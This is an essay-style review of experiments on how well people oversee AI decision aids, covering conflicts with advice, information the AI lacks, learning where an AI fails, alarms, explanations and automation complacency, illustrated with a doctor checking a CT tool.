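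Even when the tool is good, a conflict is a strong reason for her to look again, because it raises the chance of an error from 5% to 30%. If a second, independent check had the same rates and also conflicted with the tool's advice, the chance would rise to 77%. Rejecting the advice at the first conflict makes sense only if accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.4 times as bad as discarding good advice, which may well be true when the error is a missed bleed.

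If the display shares the tool's fault, Adams might notice conflicts 10% of the time whether the tool is right or wrong. Conflicts then wouldn't help her find errors, because a tool that is wrong in 5% of all cases would also be wrong in 5% of the cases she questions. In practice, a shared fault would probably explain only some of a tool's errors. If it explained half of them, she would notice a conflict in 45% of wrong cases, and the 95%-accurate tool would be wrong in 19% of the cases where she noticed a conflict, instead of 30%.

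### Very unreliable aids make oversight look better

Many of the experiments on displays use aids that fail far more often than a hospital would accept. The computer in the Mars-landing study and the AI that Cohen and colleagues tested on law-school questions were each right 60% of the time, and Mercado and colleagues' agent was right in five missions out of eight. Researchers need errors to measure whether people catch them, but with aids this poor, an overseer who rejects anything that looks odd will usually be right to do so.

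Hit rates and correct-rejection rates are more useful here than overall accuracy because readers can apply them to an AI with a different error rate. For people who saw the Martian weather, the estimated rates were about 93% and 60%. At those rates, overseers would be right more often than a computer that is 60% accurate, but with one that is 95% accurate they would be right only 91% of the time, which is less often than the computer alone.

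The rates would probably change too. Gegoff and colleagues' participants rejected fewer wrong plans when the aid had a better record. Developers also probably remove an AI's obvious mistakes first as they improve it, so the remaining ones are harder to notice. For both reasons, overseers of good systems would catch a smaller share of the errors than these experiments suggest.

### A photograph the AI never had

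Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, tested how people use information that the AI lacks. They trained a model to estimate house prices from street, city, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses from the same data, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of each house. The researchers stressed to everyone that the AI had not used the photographs. For each house, people gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final estimate.

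| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People after seeing the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Seeing the photograph significantly improved people's final estimates (p = 0.016), and only the people who saw it did significantly better than the AI alone. This is good evidence that people can use information an AI lacks to correct it, even when they are worse at the task than the AI.

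They could have done much better. In the journal version, Hemmer and colleagues calculate that if people with the photograph had always chosen the more accurate estimate, their own or the AI's, they would have reduced the AI's average error by about $62,000. They achieved about $28,000 of that reduction but added back about $13,000 of error, largely by moving away from AI estimates that were better than their own. People without the photograph had less to gain and achieved a smaller share of it (34%, compared with 45%).

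The experiment measured errors in dollars, so it gives no correct-rejection rate. The AI was also rather inaccurate. Its average error was almost a quarter of the average house price, so people had plenty to correct.

In Hemmer and colleagues' second experiment, people had the same inputs as the AI. They classified distorted photographs of things such as dogs and aeroplanes with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate overall, but the researchers had trained one to do better on the pictures that people found hard. People had more to gain from working with this model, and they did gain more. Two AIs with the same error rate can therefore differ in how easy they are to oversee, and the easier one makes its mistakes where people find the answer obvious.

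### Does it help to point out what the AI is missing?

Overseers often don't know which facts the AI has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with staff at a child-maltreatment hotline, who use an AI's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. The staff said they were unsure what information the model had. The paper also cites evidence that they used other information to avoid some errors of omission, where relying on the score alone would have left a risky case unexamined. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, where callers often tell staff things that are not in any database.

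Holstein and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether it helps to tell people what the AI is missing. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses, using eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of the eight facts: the rating of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group wasn't told that the model lacked these facts. Another read a notice at the start listing them, and a third read the notice and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house. For the first 12 houses, everyone saw the real price after each prediction.

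Everyone saw all eight facts, so the experiment tests the effect of the notices, not of the facts. People's predictions were on average about $17,800 closer to the real price than the model's. Constant reminders led experienced house-hunters to combine the model's predictions more with the facts it lacked. Without reminders, many relied on their own reading of the features, and one participant dismissed the model's predictions partly because they were "missing information". But neither kind of notice made people's predictions significantly more accurate, and the single notice at the start made less experienced people's predictions slightly less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suspect that this notice made them distrust the model in general without helping them decide when to depart from it.

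The notices may have failed because people hardly needed them. With only eight facts to consider and immediate feedback, all three groups learned to take the bathrooms and the rating of materials into account. Hotline staff might benefit more from notices, because they can have hundreds of facts about a family and don't find out straight away whether a decision was right.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports a clearer benefit in three experiments where people predicted demand for products and sometimes knew something the algorithm didn't. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time, whether or not they had useful extra information. The paper reports that this habit increased error by 20% to 61%.

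Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, but a shop manager who knows about a coming festival correctly expects 160. Averaging the two gives 130, which is too low because it gives her knowledge of the festival too little weight. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and she guesses 80, so averaging gives 90 and makes a correct prediction worse. An overseer who can only accept or reject the AI's advice has a similar problem if she overrides it at the same rate whether or not she has information the AI lacks.

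Showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. In the third experiment, people had to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced error by 34%. Adams would similarly start from the recommendation and decide how much the old scan should change it, instead of making a separate diagnosis and then compromising between the two. But starting from the recommendation risks anchoring her to it, and would not help her catch errors in how the tool interpreted the facts it had.

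### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's answer may already reflect a fact it never received. In Holstein and colleagues' data, the type of heating was one of the best single predictors of house prices, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points because other inputs, such as the year of construction, already provided most of the same information. Someone who sees old-fashioned heating and lowers the model's price would count much of the same evidence twice. Participants didn't do this, but almost all the houses they saw had the same heating, so they could easily learn that heating didn't matter.

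Professional radiologists seem to make this kind of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The context improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own knowledge, although both partly reflected the same evidence.

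A mathematical model shows what this costs. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI each have noisy evidence about some quantity, and the person combines the two as if they were independent. Her expected squared error is:

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Each τ is a precision, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy. τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, τ_H is that of the person's evidence, and τ_A is that of the AI's. λ measures how much the person's evidence and the AI's overlap.

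In an invented example with τ₀ = 1 and τ_H = τ_A = 4, the person alone and the AI alone each have an expected error of 0.20. If their evidence doesn't overlap (λ = 0), combining it reduces the error to 0.11. If they have exactly the same evidence (λ = 1 in this example), the error is 0.21, slightly worse than either alone. The person has learned nothing from the AI, but its agreement has made her more confident. This confidence is the main danger for an overseer who sees only what the AI saw, because when both have misread the same ambiguous image, their agreement feels like independent confirmation.

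Overseers can also give too much weight to a conflict. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who check facts with an AI's help and found that they responded too little to its confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they underestimated the AI's. In the Bayesian example, such an overseer might believe she raises a false conflict in 2% of cases when the true figure is 10%. With a 95%-accurate tool, she would put the chance of an error at 68% after a conflict, when the real chance is 30%.

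Both studies cast doubt on the usual arrangement, in which a person decides every case with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can stop making these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky similarly favour automating the cases where the AI is confident and leaving the rest to people, who would see its prediction. These conclusions are about overall accuracy, and an organisation that automates the confident cases would have nobody to catch the errors the AI makes in them.

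Designers could avoid some double-counting by displaying the facts that add most to what the AI already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a way to measure how much each signal adds to the decisions that people and AI systems already make. But as Holstein and colleagues note, an AI often lacks facts because nobody recorded them, and then there are no data from which to calculate their value.

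### Checking an alarm against the raw data

A control-room alarm is a decision aid that recommends only one action, so it poses a simpler version of the same problem. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm marked some containers of product as faulty, and participants chose whether to send each container back. They also had to keep ordering chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic.

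The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were. By Bayes' rule, 10% of alarms are correct if about 5% of containers are faulty, and 90% are correct if about 82% of containers are faulty.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants had nothing to check the alarm against. Of the 35 people for whom at least half of the alarms were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of all alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It was a sensible response, since they had no other way to tell a false alarm from a true one. Manzey and colleagues conclude that if an alarm is usually right and operators cannot check it, there is no real need for a person in the loop, and it would be best to automate the response.

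In the second experiment, another 80 people could open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and nobody ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, even when nine in ten were false. The table compares their decisions with the best result possible without checking, which comes from either following every alarm or ignoring every one.

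| Alarms that were right | Correct responses without checking, at best | Correct responses with the heat image available |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

Access to the raw data helped a lot when many alarms were wrong, but not when 90% were right. In that case, people checked far fewer alarms and usually just followed them. They did slightly worse than if they had followed every alarm, so they must have ignored some real ones. This happened even though the heat image was perfect, so an overseer may add little to a reliable aid even when checking would show whether the aid is right.

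People checked nearly every alarm when 10% were right but followed most of them when 90% were right, although the uncertainty was the same in both cases. The payments penalised acting on a false alarm as heavily as ignoring a true one, so Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find the first mistake more acceptable. If this tendency extends to other decision aids, overseers will be slow to check a system when it recommends action.

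Participants were more alert to the alarm missing a problem. When the share of green lights that were right fell from 98% to 93%, they went from checking almost no green lights to checking about 40% of them.

People largely kept these habits in a third experiment, in which a check took about 14 seconds. In a fourth, people had an additional task, and the cry-wolf effect returned in the group with the least reliable alarm, where three of the 12 people ignored more than 90% of alarms. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, still treat access to raw data as a remedy for the cry-wolf effect, which seems fair for operators who have time to look.

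The heat image was also independent of the alarm's errors. In a real plant, one faulty thermometer might trigger the alarm and also supply the reading the operator uses to check it, so the check would confirm the false alarm.

### Showing uncertainty or telling people what to do

Adams's old scan and the heat image show facts about a particular case, but a display can also show what nobody yet knows for certain. In *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes call this descriptive guidance when it helps people plan for themselves, and contrast it with prescriptive guidance, which tells them what to do next.

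They compared the two in a version of the computer game Minesweeper that people played on foot. Participants wore a headset that projected a grid of boxes onto the floor, and they searched for hidden mines with a simulated drone. The drone's sensor raised a false alarm for 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. Each participant played with arrows pointing to the next suggested box, with a heatmap of where the mines were likely to be, and with both.

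People finished faster with the arrows, with or without the heatmap, than with the heatmap alone. They found the combination more trustworthy and easier to interpret. They also departed from the suggested path more often when they saw the heatmap as well as the arrows. Luebbers and colleagues describe this as greater independence, which is plausible, but they don't report whether people departed from the path when the advice was bad, and someone who overrode good and bad suggestions alike would look just as independent.

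With the arrows alone, some participants followed nearly every suggestion and others often ignored the suggestions, depending on their earlier experience with AI and robots. The heatmap moved people away from both extremes. That could be valuable if it means they were judging each suggestion.

Good advice can produce false conflicts. Participants complained that the arrows sometimes changed direction abruptly when the drone found a more promising area. They thought this looked confused and hesitant, although the system was responding correctly to new information. Luebbers and colleagues propose an alert that shows which part of the map has changed and why the path is different. The alert should reduce how many conflicts people notice when the advice is right, which by Bayes' rule would make the remaining conflicts stronger evidence that the advice is wrong.

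The heatmap would be less help in catching errors in the estimated mine locations, because the arrows were based on the same estimate. The drone's readings kept updating that estimate, so if the sensor wrongly reported a mine, the heatmap would show a likely mine and the arrows would point towards it. The player could discover the mistake only by opening the box.

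## Do people learn where the AI tends to fail?

An overseer who can't judge a recommendation on its merits can still reject it if she knows the conditions in which the AI goes wrong. Suppose Adams, the emergency doctor, has learned that her CT tool raises false alarms about deep patches in patients over 65. She then has a reason to doubt the tool tonight, because she can see the man's age and the position of the patch. A rule like "it mistakes calcium for blood" would not help, since she would first have to recognise the calcium.

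Adams can learn such a rule only if she can see the conditions and the tool's failures follow them closely enough to form a pattern. She usually also needs to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, and a good tool makes so few errors that this takes a long time. If the tool is wrong on 5% of scans and half of its errors fit the pattern, she meets one example in every 40 scans. If only half of her patients have later tests that show whether the tool was right, she learns of one example in every 80 scans and needs 800 scans to learn of ten.

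In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define the error boundary as a function f(x, h(x)) that is true if the AI's recommendation h(x) is right for case x and false if it is wrong. The overseer's mental model is another function, m(x′), which is true when she trusts the AI, and x′ stands for the features of the case she can see. If those features leave out something the AI's failures depend on, even a regular pattern of failures will look random to her.

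### A game with nothing to learn except the failures

Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn error boundaries in a game about an assembly line. For each object, an AI named Marvin recommends whether to mark it as defective. The worker can accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, and workers were not supposed to learn to judge the objects themselves. Workers got feedback after every object and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

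In one version of the game, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker learned this unevenly. After an early loss, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles, eventually learned to override those too, and made another mistake on a small red one before working out that colour didn't matter. She made far fewer mistakes after about round 45. On average, workers also came closer to perfect play as the game went on.

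Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. This is a difficulty for world-state displays, which have to include the fact that marks the failures, because every other fact they show adds more rules to consider. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible rules that combine two conditions, and ten features allow 180.

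Workers also struggled when Marvin's errors only loosely followed the rule. In one condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others. The share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50% throughout, although knowing the rule would have let them choose correctly about 85% of the time. Workers did improve with practice when Marvin failed on most objects that fitted the rule but never on the others.

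The payments may explain part of this. Accepting Marvin's answers makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. In the condition with errors on both sides of the rule, accepting an answer on an object outside the rule earned one cent on average, compared with four in the cleaner conditions, so workers had little reason to figure out the rule. The results for simple rules probably look better than they should, because Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but it probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn.

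A rule that people have learned about an AI's errors can cause mistakes after the AI is updated. Suppose Adams's old tool is wrong on 10 of 100 scans, all of them deep patches in older patients. She reverses those ten recommendations and gets every scan right. An update then reduces the errors to five, none of which fit her rule. If she keeps following the rule, she overturns ten correct recommendations and accepts five wrong ones, so she gets only 85 scans right even though the tool has improved. Bansal and colleagues had found in related work that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse in this way. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore examines how to update an AI so that it stays compatible with what its users expect.

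### Expecting the AI to be equally good at everything

Unlike Marvin's objects, which meant nothing to anyone, familiar subjects come with expectations that can get in the way of learning. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, people estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores.

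People who never saw the real scores expected the AI to get three more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more. People who did see the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

People's estimates differed between topics, so they had learned something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But even after 16 sets, they underestimated the AI on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst. They expected an AI's abilities to be more correlated across topics than a person's, although the AIs and the people had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. In the first round, people underestimated the weaker AIs at maths and video games, but after seeing the results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including those two.

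This was an easy version of the problem. There were only four topics, they were labeled, and feedback came every few minutes. People overseeing a real system usually have to find the categories themselves.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

Developers may already know a good deal about where an AI fails, so they could tell people directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which explain how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

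*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 240 people. Each participant read 12 descriptions of Americans, giving their age, education, occupation and working hours. For each description, the participant either judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or delegated the judgment to an AI. Participants therefore had to predict where the AI would do better than they would, whereas in oversight people decide whether to reject a recommendation the AI has already made.

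One group of participants could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people with a PhD who earn more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for each attribute, and a third could look up both.

| Extra information | Gain in team accuracy over people without it |
|---|---|
| Incomes by attribute | 1.7 points (not significant) |
| AI's accuracy by attribute | 2.5 points (not significant) |
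| Both | 7.2 points (p = 0.003) |

People probably needed both because delegating well means comparing the AI's ability with their own. Learning that the AI is right about 75% of managers doesn't help much if they don't know how hard managers are to judge. The income figures help them estimate that difficulty, since a group in which nearly everyone earns more than $50,000 is easy to judge.

The group with both kinds of information got almost 0.9 more cases right than the group with neither. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so delegating more could have helped, but it can't explain the whole gain because the two groups differed by only about 0.7 delegated cases out of 12. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to people choosing better which cases to delegate. Part of it may also come from better answers on the cases they kept, since they had seen who tends to earn what.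 People with both kinds of information also reported a higher mental load.

Accuracy figures for single attributes can hide errors that depend on a combination of attributes. An AI might do well on PhDs overall and on part-time workers overall, but be wrong about nearly every part-time worker with a PhD.

Descriptions of failures can also mislead. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people could learn the failure patterns of large language models before using them. After being taught the patterns, people were better at anticipating failures in 10 subjects but worse in four. The paper suggests that some descriptions were harder than others to apply to a particular question.

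### Steering around a planted failure

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a user study from a large explainable AI programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which marines fight waves of enemies, and chose when to let an AI help.

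The researchers had planted failures in the AI. In certain situations, it stopped attacking the enemies and just moved towards them. For example, it did this when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The AI performed badly in about a third of the waves.

People first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations worked as an after-action review in which people replayed a recorded game, selected one of the AI's actions, and saw which conditions had led to it. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that people's mental models or performance improved significantly before the explanations, but both improved afterwards. People became better at using the AI when it would do well and leaving it out when it would fail.

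They also learned to prevent the failures. Some positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI never got into the situation where it failed. Similarly, if Adams knows that the tool fails on blurred images, she can have the man scanned again before asking for its advice. She then gets good advice instead of merely rejecting bad advice. She would not have known to do this just from judging the patch correctly.

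The planted rule about the odd number of marines combines two conditions, like the rule about small circles in the assembly-line game. Workers in that game could learn such a rule from feedback alone, but the StarCraft players seem to have needed the explanations. This isn't surprising, since a battle has far more features than a coloured shape, and few players would think to check whether they had an odd number of marines.

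Many participants started with wrong ideas about the AI and kept them. Some decided it was terrible after a few bad failures. Others rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. People described elaborate tactics when the AI was simply attacking the nearest enemy. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that some participants in another task mistakenly kept relying on an oddly behaving AI because they thought it might have insight or skill they lacked.

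The study is good evidence that people can learn where an AI fails and use that knowledge. But each planted failure followed a rule simple enough to state in one sentence. An experimenter also taught people how to use the explanations and had them read several aloud. Everyone got the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Understanding a teammate while working with it

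People have to learn from a live display while they are busy with something else. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) studied this in the building game Minecraft, where a robot teammate collects materials while a person builds a house.

In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. They could always see the game from both the person's and the robot's viewpoint. In one condition, they also saw a short phrase about the robot's current status. In another, they saw a decision tree, a diagram of the rules the robot was following.

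The explanations did not improve people's knowledge of the current state of the game, which they could already see from the two viewpoints. Both explanations did help them understand how their robot teammate made decisions, which seeing the game had not fully taught them. Only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do, including what it would do if conditions changed.

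In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot. Paleja and colleagues split them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast they could build alone. The novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. The experts were slower when they had explanations. Participants nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see its decision tree.

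So the explanation that taught people most about the robot was not the one that helped them most while they worked. The researchers measured understanding and building speed in separate studies because questions would have interrupted the task, so they couldn't tell whether the people who understood the robot best also built fastest. They also identified the experts and novices only after looking at the building times, and the groups were small. More importantly for oversight, they had designed the robot to be helpful. Experts who lost time reading about a reliable robot might have gained from the same explanation if the robot had often been wrong.

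### Does training work better than a display?

Training does not compete with the task for attention in the same way. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of training on 60 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person flew one aircraft and could give commands to an AI agent that flew another. One group read a six-page guide to the agent, another had a practice round with it, and a control group had neither.

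After four missions, participants answered three questions about what the agent would do in a given situation. People who had read the guide got 1.85 right on average, people who had practised got 1.84, and the control group got 1.50. The differences were not significant (p = 0.37). The questions seem to have had two possible answers each, so guessing would also average 1.50. Neither kind of training helped people much in predicting the agent.

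One quiz question was whether the agent would give priority to a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required at least seven more. Fewer than half of each group got this right, including the group whose guide covered the agent's decision-making algorithms. Most participants said that the formulas behind the agent's priorities were too complicated to use during the game. In the two trained groups, people with experience of AI scored lower on the quiz (1.45) than people without it (2.11). Bowers and colleagues suspect that the people with experience wrongly applied what they knew about other systems.

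The training still changed what people did. Both trained groups were quicker to give the agent the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage. The control group began to do the same in later rounds. Average scores were similar in all three groups. People who had read the guide tended to play too cautiously to reach the highest scores. Those who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a guide with structured training and free experimentation.

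*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Minecraft tool for reviewing a mission after it ends, when there is time to ask why something went wrong. The tool replays the game from both the human's and the AI's viewpoints and marks the moments when the AI made a decision, while a language model answers questions using a log of the mission. Gu and colleagues propose an experiment in which they would add random faults to the AI's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people could detect the cause, but they have not reported any results. They also cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour were clear but not consistently accurate, so a review with this kind of tool could give people a mistaken idea of where the AI tends to fail.

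None of these studies compares training with a display for the same AI. The best evidence for training comes from the StarCraft study, in which people learned the planted failures in review sessions and then used that knowledge in the game. The ship-steering students who seemed to benefit from a sentence or two about their aid's rules are further evidence for it. Training is probably the better choice for a failure that somebody has identified and can describe simply, but it doesn't replace the display. Adams can't apply a rule about patients over 65 if her screen doesn't show the patient's age, and she still has to judge the case herself for failures that nobody has identified yet.

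### How to measure what people have learned

Researchers can ask people about the AI, or they can infer people's mental model of it from the advice they accept. Kelly and colleagues point out that Bansal and colleagues only inferred it. This hardly matters in the assembly-line game because workers had little other information, so a worker who consistently overrode Marvin on small circles must have learned something about Marvin. In most tasks, people can also judge the case itself, so the Mars-landing decisions can't show that participants found the computer's error boundary.

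| Task | How researchers assessed people's model of the AI | Direct measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | Inferred it from which answers people accepted | No |
| Trivia | Asked for the AI's score on each set of questions | Yes, by topic |
| Income | Asked how well suited the AI was to each case | Yes, as a rating |
| Language-model questions | Tested whether people could anticipate failures | Yes |
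| StarCraft | Recorded people's mental models at each stage | Yes |
| Minecraft (first study) | Asked what the robot would do, among other questions | Yes, of its behaviour |
| Surveillance mission | Asked what the agent would do in three situations | Yes, of its behaviour |

Predicting what an AI will do is different from predicting whether it will be right. Someone may know that the surveillance agent will fly to the nearest target without knowing whether that is a mistake. The Minecraft and surveillance questions therefore measure only part of what an overseer needs. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* tests more directly whether people can predict an AI's errors, and argues that researchers should judge this kind of teaching by that ability instead of by the accuracy of the human-AI team.

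If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who always predicts that it will be right will be correct 95% of the time without knowing anything about where it fails. Researchers would therefore need to report separately how many failures people predicted and how often they predicted a failure that did not happen.

It also helps to ask people to explain their predictions, because an explanation can reveal whether a correct prediction came from a rule or a lucky guess. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, describes a study in which researchers showed people web searches and asked them to predict the results and explain their predictions. It is still unclear how researchers should quantify the models that people and AI systems share, according to another review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022).

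Asking people about an AI may itself make them learn more about it. Kelly and colleagues' participants estimated a score after every set of questions and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had reason to look for patterns. An overseer working through a queue of cases may learn less from the same errors because nobody asks her where the AI will fail next. People may also need time to apply what they learn. Eight of those who read the guide to the surveillance agent said they needed one or two rounds before they could put it into practice.

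## Do people use the information, and when should they get it?

Suppose Adams can open her patient's old scan with one click. The scan would show her that the bright patch is calcium, but she may not open it, because other patients are waiting and the CT tool is usually right. Bucinca (2025), in *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, argues that designers of decision aids wrongly assume that people always think about the support they get. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, for example, students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the map showed every fact they needed.

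### When is a check worth the trouble?

People can attend to only a few things at once, so checking one thing means neglecting another. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, draw on theories that treat attention as a matter of expected value. The more useful people expect a piece of information to be, the more likely they are to look at it and think it through. For an overseer who would otherwise accept a recommendation, the value of checking it is roughly:

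value of a check = e × q × L

Here e is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals this, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation. The check is worth making if its value exceeds its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparing the old scan takes Adams two minutes and would expose 80% of the tool's errors, and that she counts a wrong decision as an hour of extra work. If the tool is wrong on 20% of scans, a check saves her 9.6 minutes on average, well over the two minutes it takes. At 5% it saves 2.4 minutes and is barely worth making. At 2% it saves less than a minute, so she would do better to skip it.

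The patient may lose far more than an hour, so the hospital would want the person using the tool to check its advice even when errors are rare. But whether she checks depends on how useful she thinks checking is, and she may underestimate this. If she seldom checks, she finds few errors and thinks the tool is more reliable than it is.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of insufficient checking "automation-induced complacency". Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) write in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that it typically arises when people divide their attention between several tasks, and that inexperience, a high workload and a consistently reliable system make it more likely. By the formula, skipping a check can be reasonable for the person who skips it, although the word "complacency" suggests carelessness.

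### Does giving a reason keep people alert?

Wright and colleagues tested whether people would be less complacent if they could see an agent's reasoning. In each of two experiments, 60 novices guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and a commander reported by message whether each hazard was real or had cleared. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested a detour 18 times over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong.

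Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from the commander. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided, so the pressure came more from the competing tasks than from the time limit. Everyone had enough information to choose the route without RoboLeader.

One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. The reasons covered these too and gave the weight of each hazard. The table converts the average numbers of mistakes into rates and gives rough d′ values calculated from them.

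| What people saw | Correct-rejection rate | Hit rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards on the planned route only** | | | |
| Suggestion | 46% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 91% | 2.2 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 56% | 94% | 1.7 |
| **Hazards on both routes** | | | |
| Suggestion | 83% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Suggestion and reason | 85% | 68% | 1.5 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 75% | 74% | 1.3 |

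(Wright and colleagues' tables disagree slightly about how many good suggestions people rejected in the first experiment, but the pattern is the same either way.)

In the first experiment, a short reason greatly improved error detection (p = 0.001). People given one rejected hardly any more good suggestions, took no longer to decide and did not report a significantly higher workload. They also spotted as many threats on the cameras, with fewer false alarms. The reason probably helped because people could check it. If RoboLeader named a possible bomb, they knew which of the commander's messages to compare it with.

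Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues suggest that people didn't know how to interpret a report that was four hours old, for example, and deferred to RoboLeader. They also describe this group as overwhelmed by information, but that is harder to believe because the message was only a few characters longer and the group reported less frustration and time pressure than the group given only the reason. Six of the 12 people who got all 18 decisions right were in this group, so some people coped very well with the extra detail.

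The idea that more reasoning makes people complacent again past some point therefore rests mainly on one comparison between two groups of 20. In the second experiment, people who saw the age of the report accepted the most wrong suggestions, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

The group that caught the most errors in the first experiment also gave RoboLeader the lowest usability ratings and trusted it significantly less than the group that saw the age of the report did.

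### More of the situation, but not more discernment

Comparing the two experiments gives another test of a world-state display. Among people who saw no reasons, those who could see the hazards on both routes rejected 83% of wrong suggestions, compared with 46% for those who could not. They also rejected more good suggestions, 31% compared with 7%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good suggestions from bad, was hardly different, so the extra facts seem to have just made them warier of detours. They also took longer to decide, about 11 seconds per decision instead of eight.

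With an aid that was right two times in three, the fuller map's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People with the fuller map made 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, and people without it made 14.1. If the same rates held with an aid that was right 95% of the time, the fuller map would reduce correct decisions from about 91% to 70%.

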